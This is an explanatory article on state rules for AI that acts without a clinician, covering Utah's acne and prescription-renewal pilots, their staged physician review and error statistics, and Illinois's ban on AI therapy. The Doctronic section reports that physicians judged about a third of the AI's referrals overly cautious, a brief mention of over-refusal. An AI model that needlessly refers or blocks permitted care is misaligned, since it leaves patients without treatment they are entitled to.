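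A company could put a more useful instruction in the answer itself. The answer could tell the driver to read the names of all his tablets to a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, and mention that many pharmacies answer such questions by phone for free. He could follow that advice without knowing which tablet was the problem.

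## State decisions on AI that acts without a clinician

A chatbot can tell the bus driver to phone a pharmacist, but he still has to make the call. A state can instead require the company to arrange the checking, or ban the service, so that patients don't have to recognize a wrong answer themselves. Utah lets several companies use AI for tasks its laws normally reserve for licensed professionals, but physicians must review the AI's work, closely at first and less as evidence of safety accumulates. Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI.

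### How an acne patient gets a prescription

On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI that writes new acne prescriptions. The company says no US state regulator had authorized this before (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

A Utah patient aged 18 or older downloads the Nolla Derm app, pays $4.99 a month, verifies her identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, she has a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. She checks in weekly, and the app refers her to a clinician if she isn't improving, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. She can also message a physician at any time for free.

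She probably can't tell whether her spots are acne or rosacea, which can look similar, or whether the cream suits her. But she can see whether her skin improves, and the wrong cream usually does little lasting damage. Trying out the answer is therefore a much better check for her than it was for the man who ate sodium bromide.

Utah also reduced the risk of harm by limiting what the AI can prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of permitted drugs, all applied to the skin. The AI may not order any oral medicine for acne, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Some of these limits depend on patients answering honestly and completely,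 because a face scan can't show that someone is pregnant.

### Review in three stages

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
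| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Given the minimum stage lengths, stage 3 can't begin before December 28, 2026. Nolla doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (2026) requires the company to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

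### Results from the prescription renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with a company called Doctronic. Its AI can renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, for $4 each. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore wanted more information before about six of the renewals the AI recommended, and considered about nine of its referrals overly cautious.

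Doctronic's higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. But a second physician reviewed a case only if the first had not approved the renewal. A second reviewer might also have objected to some of the approved renewals, so 97% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The choice of figure also matters when there is a target, since a system would meet Nolla's 95% threshold at 97% but not at 91%.

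In Doctronic's own data from before the pilot, its AI matched doctors' prescription decisions in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The two comparisons may have used different kinds of cases, but the gap between them is a good reason to test a system on real patients before relaxing the review.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This result is encouraging, but physicians and an AI can agree on a renewal that both should have questioned. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

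About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data published by radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That total doesn't measure how many of the other patients got their medicine from a physician instead and how many gave up.

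### What 100 cases without a serious error can prove

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. Then:

> Chance of no serious error in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the highest error rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance of seeing no errors. It is close to 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

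| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 418 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Finding no serious errors in stage 1 would rule out a serious error rate of one in ten cases, but not one in 50. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no serious errors in 100 cases and a 61% chance in 500. If the company then served 100,000 people, the AI would make a serious error with about 100 of them.

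This uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne creams, because serious harm is rare even when the prescription is wrong, but it is harder to accept for heart and diabetes medicines. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, which might have included only a handful for some types of drug. The state later changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, with physicians reviewing the next 1,000 in each group afterwards. This is an improvement, but 250 error-free renewals of asthma medicines would still be compatible with a serious error rate of 1 in 84.

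Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians disagreed with five of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the AI would meet the 95% target, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%.

In stage 1, the target of no serious adverse events is a very weak test of the AI, because two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it. A dangerous prescription that they stop harms no one, so it doesn't count against the target. The state would learn more by counting the dangerous prescriptions the physicians stopped.

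### Errors that the reviewers miss

The table assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only some, a clean record proves less:

> Highest compatible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (cases reviewed × share of serious errors the reviewers catch)

The physicians who used the dermatology assistant CORA corrected about a third of its wrong answers. If Utah's reviewers did no better and found no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 9%. If they found none in 500 cases, it could still be about 1.8%. Two physicians who each caught a third of the errors independently would together catch 56%, but both see the same recommendation and may miss the same errors.

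Reviewers will probably do better on acne than those physicians did on hard exam-style questions. But automation bias may grow after weeks of approving sound prescriptions, so a physician who has approved 90 in a row may look less carefully at the 91st. People also miss more errors when errors are rare.

Utah could measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and blocking them from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 45 of 50, the state could adjust its estimates for the errors they miss, but if they caught only 20, it would know not to move to the next stage. Reviewers could also decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, which would show how often seeing it changes their minds.

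In stage 3, each prescription has only a 10% chance of being in the monthly sample. If the AI made three serious errors in a month, there would be a 27% chance that the sample contained at least one. Otherwise, the review depends mostly on patients reporting side effects or being referred to a clinician. Patients can report a burning rash, but they are much less likely to report that nobody noticed a suspicious mole beside the acne, which a dermatologist might have spotted.

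The evidence also applies only to the version of the AI that physicians reviewed. A Doctronic co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it had been overly cautious. Some patients would get their medicines faster, but the new version might approve renewals that the old one had rightly referred to a physician. The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned that vendors may be able to change an AI substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The simplest answer is to restart the count after any change that affects which prescriptions the AI approves.

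### Objections from doctors and the federal position

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who renew without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

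The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that patients still had to see a clinician at regular intervals. This was a good defense of the pilot's stage at the time, but the board's concern applies more to the later stages, when most patients will get renewals that no physician has seen. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

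The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", Axios reported. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects less to AI prescribing than to companies setting their own benchmarks and persuading regulators to accept them. He wants national standards, like those for new doctors, that an AI must meet before it treats anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, with advice from outside clinicians. The office also says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher.

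Bressman also argues that Doctronic's software is a medical device under FDA guidance. The federal exemption for clinician software would not cover an AI that prescribes before any professional has reviewed the decision. But FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so for now the state's agreements are the main protection for patients.

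### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and bars companies from offering or advertising therapy through AI. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and supporting tasks such as keeping notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the output. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the client must consent first. But therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

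The state's professional regulator, which enforces the law, argued that people deserve care from qualified professionals, not from computer programs that may harm them. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned the public not to treat chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional.

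States also have practical reasons to regulate AI therapy more strictly than AI acne treatment. A physician can review a photograph, a questionnaire and a prescription in minutes, while a month of conversations could take hours to read. A chatbot's replies to someone in despair can't be limited to a short list of safe options, as acne prescriptions can, and a weekly review could come too late for a person who is suicidal. The condition that led clients to seek advice may also leave them unable to judge it.

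Critics object that the ban takes help away from people who can't find or afford a therapist. The same objection arises in law, and the ban does little to address it. Slingshot AI blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois and complained that the ban covered apps like its own but left general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is partly right. Someone in distress can still open ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer as therapy. The ban may therefore push some people from apps designed for mental health toward chatbots that nobody designed or tested for that purpose.

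### What evidence would widen access

In Utah, a company can earn wider access by meeting published targets, and the state can withdraw that access at any time. Illinois set no such targets, so even a company with excellent results would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

In 2025, before Illinois acted, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported in *NEJM AI* a trial in which 210 adults either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or waited for access to it. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users, more than in the waiting group. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial was far too small to rule out rare but serious harms. But the researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when the chatbot replied inappropriately or a participant seemed to be at risk, so people can check AI therapy from outside,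 at least for a hundred or so users at a time.

Utah also has a law on mental health chatbots, which limits what they can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The law keeps the chatbots available, but knowing that a therapist is a machine doesn't help a client tell good advice from bad. Arguably, Utah's law is too weak for AI therapy and Illinois's is too rigid.

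Illinois could keep its general ban but let a few companies run trials in which clinicians read conversations as they happen and the number of clients is limited. The trials should compare how clients fare with how similar people without a therapist fare, because agreement with clinicians can't show whether clients are better off. Utah should make the same comparison in its pilots, including how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine.
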